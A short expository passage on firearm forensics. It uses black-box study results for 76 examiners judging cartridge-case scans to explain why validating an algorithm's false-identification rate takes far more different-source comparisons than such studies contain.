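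A project described by Lilien (2019), in *Firearm Forensics Black-Box Studies for Examiners and Algorithms*, shows why such comparisons need more items than examiner studies usually have. Examiners studied three-dimensional scans of cartridge cases on a screen, the same kind of data that a program reads. The test sets contained 17 same-source and 23 different-source comparisons, and 76 examiners gave these answers:

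| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source (491 answers) | 453 | 38 | 0 |
| Different-source (693 answers) | 3 | 254 | 436 |

A fair comparison would set a program's upper cutoff so that it also made false identifications on 0.4 percent of different-source pairs, then check whether it identified more than the examiners' 92 percent of same-source pairs. But the 693 answers come from many people judging the same 23 comparisons, while a program that always gives the same pair the same score has only 23 results, so its lowest possible false positive rate above zero on this test is 4.3 percent. A rate of 0.4 percent is one false identification in about 230 different-source pairs, so setting the cutoff reliably would take thousands of pairs from many guns.
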